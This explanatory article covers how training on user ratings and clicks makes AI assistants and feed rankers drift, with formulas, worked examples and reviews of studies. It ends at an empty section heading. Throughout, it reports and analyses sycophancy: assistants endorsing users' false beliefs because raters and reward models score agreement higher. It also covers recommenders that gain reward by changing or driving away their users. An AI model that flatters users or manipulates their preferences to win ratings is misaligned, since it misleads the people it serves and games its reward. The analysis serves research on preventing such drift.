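# Feedback loops from user ratings and clicks in AI assistants and ranking models

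## How user reactions train assistants and feeds

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write a reply to whatever a person types. The companies behind them record how people react to those replies, such as by giving a thumbs up or a heart, choosing between two versions of an answer, or returning the next day. Some companies then train later versions of the model on these records. Social media platforms have long logged which posts people click, like and answer, and used those logs to train the models that order the feed. A user signal here means any recorded reaction, from a chat or a feed, that a company uses in training.

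Both practices raise a similar worry. As a model gets better at earning reactions, it may come to favour whatever provokes strong ones, whether pleasant (enjoyment of a compliment) or hostile (anger at a political opponent). How far this happens depends a good deal on how reactions enter training.

### One turn of the assistant's loop

A language model can write many different replies to any prompt, some much more likely than others. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over these replies. The base policy is the policy before a given round of tuning. Tuning changes the probabilities, so a reply that the base policy would have produced one time in fifty may afterwards appear one time in ten.

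To train an assistant to give replies that users like, a company needs a score for every reply the model tries out in training, but users never see most of those replies. The company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will react to a reply, and uses its scores to train the assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. The researchers took conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, marked a reply 1 if the user had put a heart on it and 0 if not, and trained a fairly small language model to predict the mark from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it.

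To train the assistant, developers have it write several replies to the same prompt (four, in the Meta work), score them with the reward model, and make the best one more likely next time. User reactions are rarely the only score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says ChatGPT's reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and stresses that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote the document after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

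Most methods also include a brake. In schematic form, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × distance from a reference policy

where the reference is usually the base policy or something close to it, the distance is a measure of how differently the two policies spread their probability (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL), and β sets the price of moving away. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes toward high-reward replies at that price. A larger weight on hearts raises the pressure toward hearts, and so does a smaller β. This matters because the reward model only predicts. It has learned from replies that earlier models gave, and its guesses are less trustworthy for replies unlike those.

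Before release, the company usually runs an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If A/B results decide which candidate a company ships, it can select for user reactions even when it leaves them out of the reward.

When people's reactions to one version train the next, the process is a closed loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents one at Meta, for the chat characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built fifteen successive models, seven before the public launch and then eight on public traffic. In each cycle, they gathered conversations with the current model, trained new reward models, tuned the next chat model and tested it on users. The new reward models were necessary. One trained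 on preference data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of pairs from its newest batch, but in only 57.2% of pairs from the October batch, where guessing would give 50%.

The main reward in that loop came from trained annotators rather than from user reactions such as hearts and thumbs. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy and ended up using only two of them (whether the user continues, and thumbs up) to help select training examples. Users mostly supplied the conversations and, through the A/B tests, an evaluation of each new model.

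### Ratings from users and judgements from annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to tune an assistant, relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines to pick the better of two replies to a prompt. A reward model then learns a score r for each reply such that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the effects of the prompt, the topic and the mood of the conversation largely cancel out.

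When a user reacts to a reply with a heart, there is no alternative reply to compare it with. The user may have liked the last message or the whole conversation, or may just have been in a good mood. Han and colleagues tested how much the missing comparison reduces a reward model's accuracy. They took a public set of annotated pairs, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It ranked replies only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the labels still came from annotators, so the test doesn't cover the other ways in which users differ from annotators.

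Users differ from annotators mainly in having no instructions. Annotators can be told to check a fact or to give credit for an appropriate refusal. In the project by Nie and colleagues, they had to mark replies that refused without good reason or repeated a stock phrase. Users do this only if they feel like it, and they rarely react at all. About one Meta AI message in a thousand received a heart. The reactions therefore come from a self-selected group, at moments they choose. At Meta, hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what Han and colleagues call AI bonding, and users tended not to reward refusals, including appropriate ones.

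Companies want these signals partly because they cost nothing to label and come in bulk. The heart predictor was trained on a million conversations, a hundred thousand of which had a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes roughly a hundred million messages, which a large chatbot has. The better argument for these signals is that they come from users themselves. Annotators working from a rubric stand in for users, and Han and colleagues argue that they do so less well as a product reaches people with very different goals.

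Annotators also disagree with each other more than one might expect. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies for which was more engaging. Training on these judgements barely improved how often a reward model matched one annotator picked at random (from 59% to about 60% at best, for a model that scores each reply separately). On the pairs where all three agreed, the match rose from 67% to 71%. When the question is this subjective, much of any single judgement is noise, whoever gives it.

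### One turn of the feed's loop

A feed-ranking model orders existing posts. The best-documented case is X, formerly Twitter, which has published parts of its code since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the 2025 code release. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user does and doesn't follow. Models score each candidate, and filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user. A last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

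The scoring is where reactions come in. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, for fifteen kinds of reaction in the 2025 code. The system then computes

score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

and, apart from some later adjustments, the highest scores go to the top. This is called engagement-based ranking. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful line through the formula. Predicting reactions is forecasting, and a forecast can be right or wrong. The weights are a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth. In 2023 Twitter valued a reply at 13.5, a retweet at 1.0 and a like at 0.5; in weights that X published in August 2026, the reply had fallen to 5.0.

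Two invented posts show how much depends on that judgement. Both score columns use the same predictions and the same 2023 weights for retweets and likes.

| | Chance of reply | Chance of retweet | Chance of like | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 1% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 3% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Post A ranks higher under the older weight because it draws more replies, while the newer weight favors Post B, which gets more likes. Under both weights, a grateful reply counts the same as a furious one.

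Outsiders often cannot see how much weight a ranking system gives each reaction. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights in X's 2025 code, all with a default of 0.0, because X sets the working values elsewhere. An auditor could tell which reactions the system predicted, but not which ones raised a post's ranking.

Users' reactions to the posts a feed shows them affect what it shows later. The prediction models are trained on records of past engagement, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), so this week's clicks become training data for a later model. Clicks can also affect the feed more quickly, because the ranking model takes each user's recent likes, replies and shares as input whenever it builds a feed, according to X's description of its May 2026 code release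 (X, 2026). A click can therefore change what that person sees next before any model is retrained.

### What "engagement" runs together

Explicit signals are actions the user intends as a judgement, such as a thumbs down, a like or a choice between two replies. Implicit signals are behaviour from which the company infers a judgement, such as time spent on a post or a visit the next day. Nie and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether a user carried on within ten minutes of a reply. Usage of these terms varies, and Han and colleagues call hearts implicit even though users tap them deliberately.

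Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula seemed to leave out "dwell", a pause on a post while scrolling, because people stare at things they would never endorse. X's 2026 list of predicted reactions includes dwell.

"Engagement" is often used without distinguishing between at least three things: approval of a single reply or post, the strength of a person's feelings, and return or time spent. No button directly measures how strongly someone feels. On return and time spent, Nie and colleagues are more careful than most. For a one-week test, they define breadth as the average share of measurement periods in which a user engages at all, and depth as the average amount of activity among those who engage.

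A reply can earn a good rating, keep someone using the assistant, or stir strong feeling without doing all three. Suppose someone thanks an assistant for help with a letter. A warm farewell may well get a heart, but the conversation then ends. Asking whether they would like a second letter drafted would get no heart but lead to another ten minutes of use. Neither reply would stir strong feeling. A reply that took the user's side in a family quarrel might, whether or not it got a heart.

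In Meta's data, Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. When they tuned models toward hearts and tested them on live users, the models ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often. Nie and colleagues similarly found that users tended not to rate the assistant's early clarifying questions but gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, which trained the predictor to prefer long answers over questions.

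Yet new Meta AI users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who enjoy the product probably leave more hearts and also return more, even if hearts tend to fall on the last message of the day. But this correlation describes users, and gives little reason to expect that training a model to get more hearts will bring anyone back.

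### Toward what, and compared with what

Drift here means an unintended change in what a model writes or selects, caused by training on user signals. For example, a company might train its assistant to please users and end up with one that keeps saying goodbye. An intended change, such as making the assistant more cheerful, is not drift.

Any claim that user reactions make a system drift has to specify the direction. Drift toward warmth and flattery and drift toward anger and contempt are separate hypotheses, and evidence for the first provides little support for the second. For example, a record of hearts on kind messages contains almost no information about how users would react to cruel ones.

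The choice of baseline also matters. Han and colleagues trained three models identically except for the weight on hearts, so any difference between them is probably due to that weight. Comparing this year's assistant with last year's would also include the effects of every other change the company made. For a feed, the baseline might be the same posts in chronological order, or the posts people choose when asked what they want to see (their stated preference). These two baselines can lead to different conclusions.

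The number of training rounds also matters. A single round of training on old reactions can cause drift, as it did with the farewells, but it can't show whether the drift reinforces itself. Once farewells are more common, the next batch of data contains more of them. The next reward model will again steer the assistant toward more farewells if users still give them hearts at the old rate, or toward fewer if users have grown tired of them.

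## What theory predicts about drift

The drift toward farewells is one case of a general result that applies to any trait and any reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why assistants often become more sycophantic (readier to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or good judgement) during the stage of training meant to improve them.

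### What one round does to a trait

Tuning toward a reward, with a price on moving away from the base policy, has an exact solution on paper. A perfect optimiser would give every reply the probability

new probability = base probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

where r is the reply's reward and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's replies, which keeps the total at 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for the optimisation pressure itself, so their β is the inverse of the price in the earlier formula. From here on β has their meaning, and a larger β means that training pushes harder. A reply that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of e^β. A reply that the base policy never gives stays at zero.

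Now pick a trait that a reply either has or lacks, such as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Write g = 1 for replies with the trait and g = 0 for the rest. Tuning changes the share of replies with the trait by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

where the covariance runs over the base policy's replies to one prompt. It is positive when replies with the trait carry more weight, on average, than replies without it. A trait therefore grows exactly when it is positively correlated, under the base policy, with e^(βr).

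Flattery becomes more common if the reward model scores flattering replies above the other replies to the same message, and the same is true of contempt. The formula does not include the strength of the user's reaction or the reason for the higher score. If replies with farewells score higher, farewells become more common, even if users meant their heart reactions for the whole conversation.

Under weak pressure the condition gets simpler. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the trait's share is roughly

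β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

where p is the trait's share under the base policy. One can then predict the direction of drift by scoring a batch of replies and comparing two averages.

### A worked example

Suppose the base policy endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, every endorsement earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β is 2. The weight e^(βr) is then larger for endorsements by a factor of e^(2 × 0.5) = e, or about 2.72, and tuning multiplies the odds of endorsement by that factor. The odds start at 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 and rise to 1.16, which is a rate of 54%. (The weak-pressure formula gives 51%, so it is already a little off.)

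The company could then make the tuned model its new base policy and repeat the process. The last column shows the same repeated process for a base policy that starts out endorsing the belief only 1% of the time.

| | Odds of endorsement | Rate, starting from 30% | Rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.43 | 30% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 1.16 | 54% | 2.7% |
| After round 2 | 3.17 | 76% | 6.9% |
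| After round 3 | 8.61 | 90% | 17% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift scales with p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. A single round of tuning therefore has almost nothing to amplify in a base policy that puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer, whatever the user believes. Over repeated rounds, this confidence only delays the shift. In this example, a fifth round would take the second policy to 60%.

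The example assumes a fixed reward, so users never tire of agreement and nobody corrects the reward model. It also leaves out anything that would offset that reward, such as a separate reward for accuracy. Finally, it assumes that each round measures distance from the latest model, so three rounds at β = 2 amount to one round at β = 6. If the company kept the original model as its reference, training against the same reward would stop at 54% no matter how many rounds it ran.

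### When a few extreme replies decide

Under strong pressure, tuning can make the kind of response with the lower average score more common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 endorsements score 0 and the remaining one scores 5, perhaps because it is unusually charming. Corrections then average 1 and endorsements 0.05. If the base policy endorses 30% of the time, tuning lowers endorsement to 22% at β = 0.5 but raises it to 93% at β = 2. At β = 2, a charming endorsement has a weight of e^10, about 22,000, while a correction has a weight of about 7. These numbers adapt a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues in which the reversal runs the other way, with strong pressure suppressing the trait.

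A trial at mild pressure can therefore mislead a developer even about the direction of drift. Training can reinforce the charming replies only if they turn up in the samples, and they make up 0.3% of the base policy's output. With four samples per prompt, one would appear for roughly one prompt in eighty. Over many thousands of prompts, that is probably often enough for the model to learn from, provided that charm carries over from one prompt to the next.

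A company can also apply pressure without tuning anything. In best-of-N selection, the assistant drafts N replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Selection multiplies a reply's probability by

N × U^(N − 1)

where U is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher. With N = 4, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely to reach the user, and a median reply half as likely. Again a trait grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight. Only rank counts, so a score of 5 has no advantage over a score of 2 if both come first, but the best replies still take over as N grows. In the example with the charming endorsements, choosing the best of 4 brings endorsement down to 2%, while choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to 95%.

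Feed ranking resembles best-of-N sampling with a large N, although the candidate posts are not independent draws from one policy and the user sees more than one of them. If the comparison holds, the top of the feed depends on which kind of post gets the highest scores. Angry posts could then fill the first screen even if they score lower on average than calm ones.

### Where the gap in reward comes from

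Optimisation amplifies an existing gap in the reward, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the people who compare replies. Only pairs in which one reply endorses the belief and the other corrects it can shift the scores of endorsing replies relative to correcting ones. If raters' choices fit the σ formula used in standard RLHF and data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, averaged over these mixed pairs.

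A modest bias is enough to cause this drift. If raters pick the endorsement in 62% of mixed pairs, and this rate is the same for every pair, the result is the gap of 0.5 that moved the worked example from 30% to 90% in three rounds.

Endorsement can win most comparisons and still become rarer, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten endorsements to a correction 60% of the time, but reject the remaining tenth, which are especially grovelling, 99% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak tuning would make endorsement rarer. The average log-odds can also fail to predict the reward gap when preferences run in a circle, with raters choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of scores can fit them. In one constructed case, Shapira and colleagues find an average log-odds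 of 0.32 in favour of endorsement but a mean reward gap of −0.07 against it. They prove that the average log-odds still determines the direction if it is large compared with the error in fitting scores to the preferences.

Raters may favour replies that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes, so balancing the two sides in a dataset won't remove this bias. There is evidence that raters favour agreement, but the reason is less clear. They may find an agreeing reply kinder or more tactful, or they may share the user's false belief and reward what looks to them like a correct answer.

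Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They have not tested this. If they are right, user signals are especially likely to make sycophancy worse, because a user who gives a thumbs up is always rating a reply to their own message.

The comparison argument applies directly when users choose between two replies. It applies less directly to hearts, where the reward model predicts a reaction to a single reply. The covariance rule applies in both cases because it takes the reward as given.

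### A penalty on agreement

If the reward favours endorsement of false beliefs, a developer can subtract something from the reward of every reply that endorses one. Shapira and colleagues derive how much. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the base policy's endorsements and m₀ the same average among its corrections. The penalty is

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the worked example λ comes to 0.5, which cancels the gap and holds the rate at 30%. Of all the policies that endorse no more often than the base policy, this one is the closest to what tuning would otherwise have produced, so it gives up as little as possible of whatever else the reward has taught.

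The right penalty depends on the pressure. In the example with the charming endorsements, it is zero at β = 0.5 and 1.7 at β = 2. The penalty only prevents an increase in endorsements of false beliefs, so a base policy that endorses them 30% of the time will continue to do so.

The practical difficulty is detecting which prompts contain a false belief and which replies endorse it, since many replies do so through selective framing without explicitly agreeing. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations, with one shared penalty instead of a separate one for each prompt. Any such detector makes mistakes, and strong tuning will then favour the endorsements it misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement score from the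 reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N.

### How often public reward models favour agreement

To find out how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, many from the benchmarks TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they told the model to support the user's stance in 64 replies and to stick to the facts in another 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

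On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, endorsements scored higher on average than corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but a third or so is a lot for questions with known answers. The measurement is rough because the two sets of replies came from different instructions, and part of the gap may reflect higher scores for an encouraging tone. Some prompts also contain no factual error, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

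To predict drift, they then sorted prompts by the sign of the gap. They had another model (a version of Llama 3 with no preference tuning) draft N replies to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the replies, so this is a weaker test than it might seem. But it does show that a gap measured on one model's replies carries over to another's.

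A public version of the same Llama model, tuned on human preferences, was more sycophantic over the whole prompt set than the untuned one. This fits the theory only loosely. If the reward favours corrections on most prompts, overall sycophancy can rise only if increases on the remaining prompts outweigh the decreases on most, or if the public model was trained on a different reward. All of this work concerns reward models built from comparisons, and none of it used heart or thumb ratings.

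### Retraining on what users pick

A model can drift in the same way without a reward model. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and anyone can train a new model on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each generation of a model trains only on outputs that users picked from the previous generation.

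They assume that a user who sees K outputs picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes it. When K is large, one round of picking and retraining multiplies each output's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the earlier reweighting with β = 1. After t rounds, although no one trained the model to maximise r, it is the same as the model that a single run of RLHF with β = t would produce.

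Choosing from fewer outputs slows this down. With K = 2, the usual side-by-side comparison, an output's probability can at most double in each round. If endorsing a false belief is again worth 0.5 more to users than correcting it, choosing from pairs raises the endorsement rate from 30% to 35% in the first round and to about 84% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average therefore rises fastest when outputs differ a lot in appeal, and it stops rising only when those differences are gone. In the limit, the model produces only the best-liked outputs that the first generation could make, but it keeps the variety among outputs that are equally liked.

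Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier in place of users. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on the 2,500 selected. When selection favoured planes, almost all the model's pictures were planes after ten rounds. In a second run, selection favoured any picture the classifier could classify confidently. This did not directly favour any class, but some classes are easier to recognise than others, so their shares grew steadily more unequal. Similarly, users who simply pick the clearest answer could make an assistant overconfident, if overconfident answers happen to read more clearly.

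### When users change too

The discussion so far has treated users' tastes as fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) allow them to change. In their model, a user has some level of interest in each item (a single video or a whole category), and seeing the item changes that interest. They call the interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting level. In the weak form, it may return along the way, while in the strong form it moves away permanently.

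For strong degeneracy, it is enough that the system keeps showing an item and that the user's interest in it changes in steps of limited size, tends to rise once it is high, and tends to fall once it is low. The conditions on interest concern only the user, but the recommender controls how often each item appears and therefore how fast interest in it moves toward an extreme.

Jiang and colleagues simulated this with 100 items, five of which the system showed at each of 5,000 steps. After a click, the user's interest in an item moved by a small fixed amount, and after no click it moved by the same amount in the opposite direction. Of the five recommenders they compared, degeneration was fastest with one that was given which items would shift the user's interest most. It was slower with one that was given the user's exact current interests, and slower again with two standard learning algorithms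 that mix showing items that have done well so far with trying new ones. It was slowest with one that picked items at random. With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items, those whose appeal grew fastest with clicks.

Better predictions therefore generally sped up degeneration, but there was an exception. Adding a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests made degeneration faster, because it led to recommendations of items in which the user's interest had more room to grow. Adding more noise slowed degeneration. Even random choice eventually led to degeneration, which supports the claim that the cause is how users respond to exposure.

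Both the model and its users can change in an assistant's feedback loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the retraining model of Ferbach and colleagues so that users' tastes move partway toward the model's current output after each round. The model ends up with what users liked best from the start if their tastes are fixed, but if their tastes move, it can end up with any one kind of output. A kind that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. An accident in an early version could therefore become permanent, and users surveyed later would say they were satisfied.

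The experiments support this only in part. A CIFAR-10 model went from about 10% planes to over 95% in 20 rounds when its users initially preferred planes, and it shifted to cats when they initially preferred cats. But because these users held their preference at full strength from the start, and their tastes moved by only 1% of the remaining distance each round, selection alone would have produced much the same result.

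### The incentive to change the people who give feedback

In these models, tastes shift as a side effect, but a system might also score better because they shift. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, by changing what users like so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change may be harmless or even welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions.

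An incentive to change users can exist without training being able to act on it. Changing users raises reward only later, and an algorithm that considers only the immediate result of each recommendation can't link that reward to its cause. Adding a second layer of selection can let training act on the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

Their simplest demonstration has a program predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess is normally zero for both. The researchers added a loophole in which guessing above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, making later guesses more accurate. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not use the loophole. Programs often learned to use it under population-based training, which trains several copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.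 In a simulated news recommender, the same method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The researchers had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can bring them about but is little evidence of how large they would be in real life.

An A/B test that decides which version of an assistant ships adds a second layer of selection on top of training. If the test runs long enough for a version to change its users, and the company picks the version users return to most, it may pick one that succeeded partly by changing them, even if each version was trained only to do well on its next reply. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. With an assistant, this would mean moving users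 between versions during the test. Context swapping worked in the simple demonstrations but failed in the simulated news recommender. Experiments with simulated users address the separate question of whether a model can learn to manipulate users within a single conversation.

Another approach is to estimate the changes before release. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that learns from data how users' preferences respond to recommendations, then predicts how a new recommender would change them. To judge whether a shift is safe, one compares it with a baseline, such as the user's initial preferences or those the user would have developed under random recommendations. In simulation, recommenders penalized for deviating from these baselines stayed significantly closer to them. The method needs a model of how preferences produce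 choices, and because nobody can observe preferences directly, it can be checked only against behaviour.

### When theory predicts no drift

Tuning leaves a policy unchanged if all its replies to a prompt earn the same reward. Ferbach et al. and Wei et al. both prove that, for retraining on users' picks alone, no other policy stays unchanged. Users nearly always like some replies better than others, so theory predicts some change in nearly every case. A particular trait, such as flattery, can still stay level if it is uncorrelated with the weight, or decline if the correlation is negative.

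A small increase in the weight on a user signal can turn a slow decline in sycophancy into growth, even when another reward favours corrections. When a company adds several rewards together, the overall gap between endorsements and corrections is the sum of each reward's gap multiplied by its weight. Han and colleagues at Meta used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness. Suppose the helpfulness score is 0.1 higher for corrections and the safety score is neutral. With their weight of 0.1 on hearts, the combined reward would favour endorsements only if the heart score were more than 0.7 higher for them. With their weight of 0.3, a gap above about 0.23 would be enough.

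Fresh data from outside the loop can limit drift but don't prevent it. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the run with the confident classifier on a mixture of two-thirds real photographs and one-third selected ones. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, while average reward rose for a time and then levelled off. Drift was greater with a smaller proportion of real photographs in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, where users again preferred planes. For four of the other classes, an even share would have been 10% each. They ended between 9.7% and 11.3% with 80% real photographs, but between 5.9% and 7.7% with 50%.

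Wei and colleagues also prove that enough outside data leads to a single end point, whatever the model and its users were like at the start. But even if users are only moderately choosy, the proof requires that less than 0.3% of the training data come from their picks, so the experiments lie far outside its guarantee. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports, however, that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model from hostile users who deliberately picked bad outputs.

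Loops can also settle because people tire of things. In the simplest version of the model by Jiang and colleagues, each exposure changes interest by k times its current level, plus a constant. If k is positive, interest grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest approaches a resting level however often the system shows the item. With k = −0.5, for example, each exposure halves the remaining distance. A steady supply of new items has a similar effect if the recommender shows them, since no single item then appears often enough to change interest much. In the simulations, this stopped degeneration under random choice and both learning algorithms, provided the pool grew fast enough, but not under the two recommenders that were given the user's interests or how they would change. Jiang and colleagues assumed their users' responses and did not measure them, so the sign of k for compliments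 or for insults is still an empirical question.

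## What people reward when they rate a reply

Shapira and colleagues argue that drift starts with what raters favour. Researchers have studied these preferences among paid annotators, experimental subjects, visitors to public voting sites and people rating their own conversations. In most studies, replies that agree with the user get better ratings, but the effect is often small, and in one large dataset it nearly disappears.

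### Agreement in annotators' choices

An early attempt to find out what annotators reward came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted

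chance of preferring A to B = σ(sum over features of weight × comparison)

where the comparison is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. On pairs it had not seen, the formula predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture much of what such a model can learn from these choices.

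Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A reply that wins 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.24 in log-odds, and under the idealised formula with β = 2, that would raise a trait's share of replies from 30% to 41% in one round. This assumes the replies are otherwise equal, but a reply that endorses a false belief usually loses some of its advantage because it is less truthful.

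Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. To identify inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of test examples. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where anyone can compare two models) and Community Alignment (for which annotators in five countries chose among four replies).

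| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Users of a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less), all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
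| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators like agreement and so teach models to flatter. The gaps are modest, and many of the larger ones occur where agreement was appropriate. This is a fair reading of the annotators, but it is less reassuring about the models. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 62% used in the worked example of drift. A reward model trained on ratings that favor agreement with valid claims may also learn to favor agreement in general, a risk the researchers raise themselves.

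The last row of the table covers claims roughly like insisting that it was fine to read a partner's private messages. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23 points and crowdworkers favoured it by 3, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. As the consequences of a claim went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

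Of these three groups, only the Arena voters are ordinary users asking their own questions. The pattern therefore fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. This is only weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in topics, the models that wrote the replies, and what raters were asked to judge.

### Errors that raters cannot spot

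Some raters reward a false reply because it convinces them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why, alongside one that endorsed it persuasively. For each endorsement, they had a model draft 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people without internet access judged each pair.

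The crowdworkers usually preferred the reply that corrected a user's misconception to the one that endorsed it, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because they were not the user in the example and had no pride at stake. The reward model behind Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above an explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above an accurate but unexplained correction 95% of the time.

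Raters who know more or have time to check should help with this problem. They would help less with someone who already knows the facts and wants to hear that they behaved decently.

### Advice about one's own quarrels

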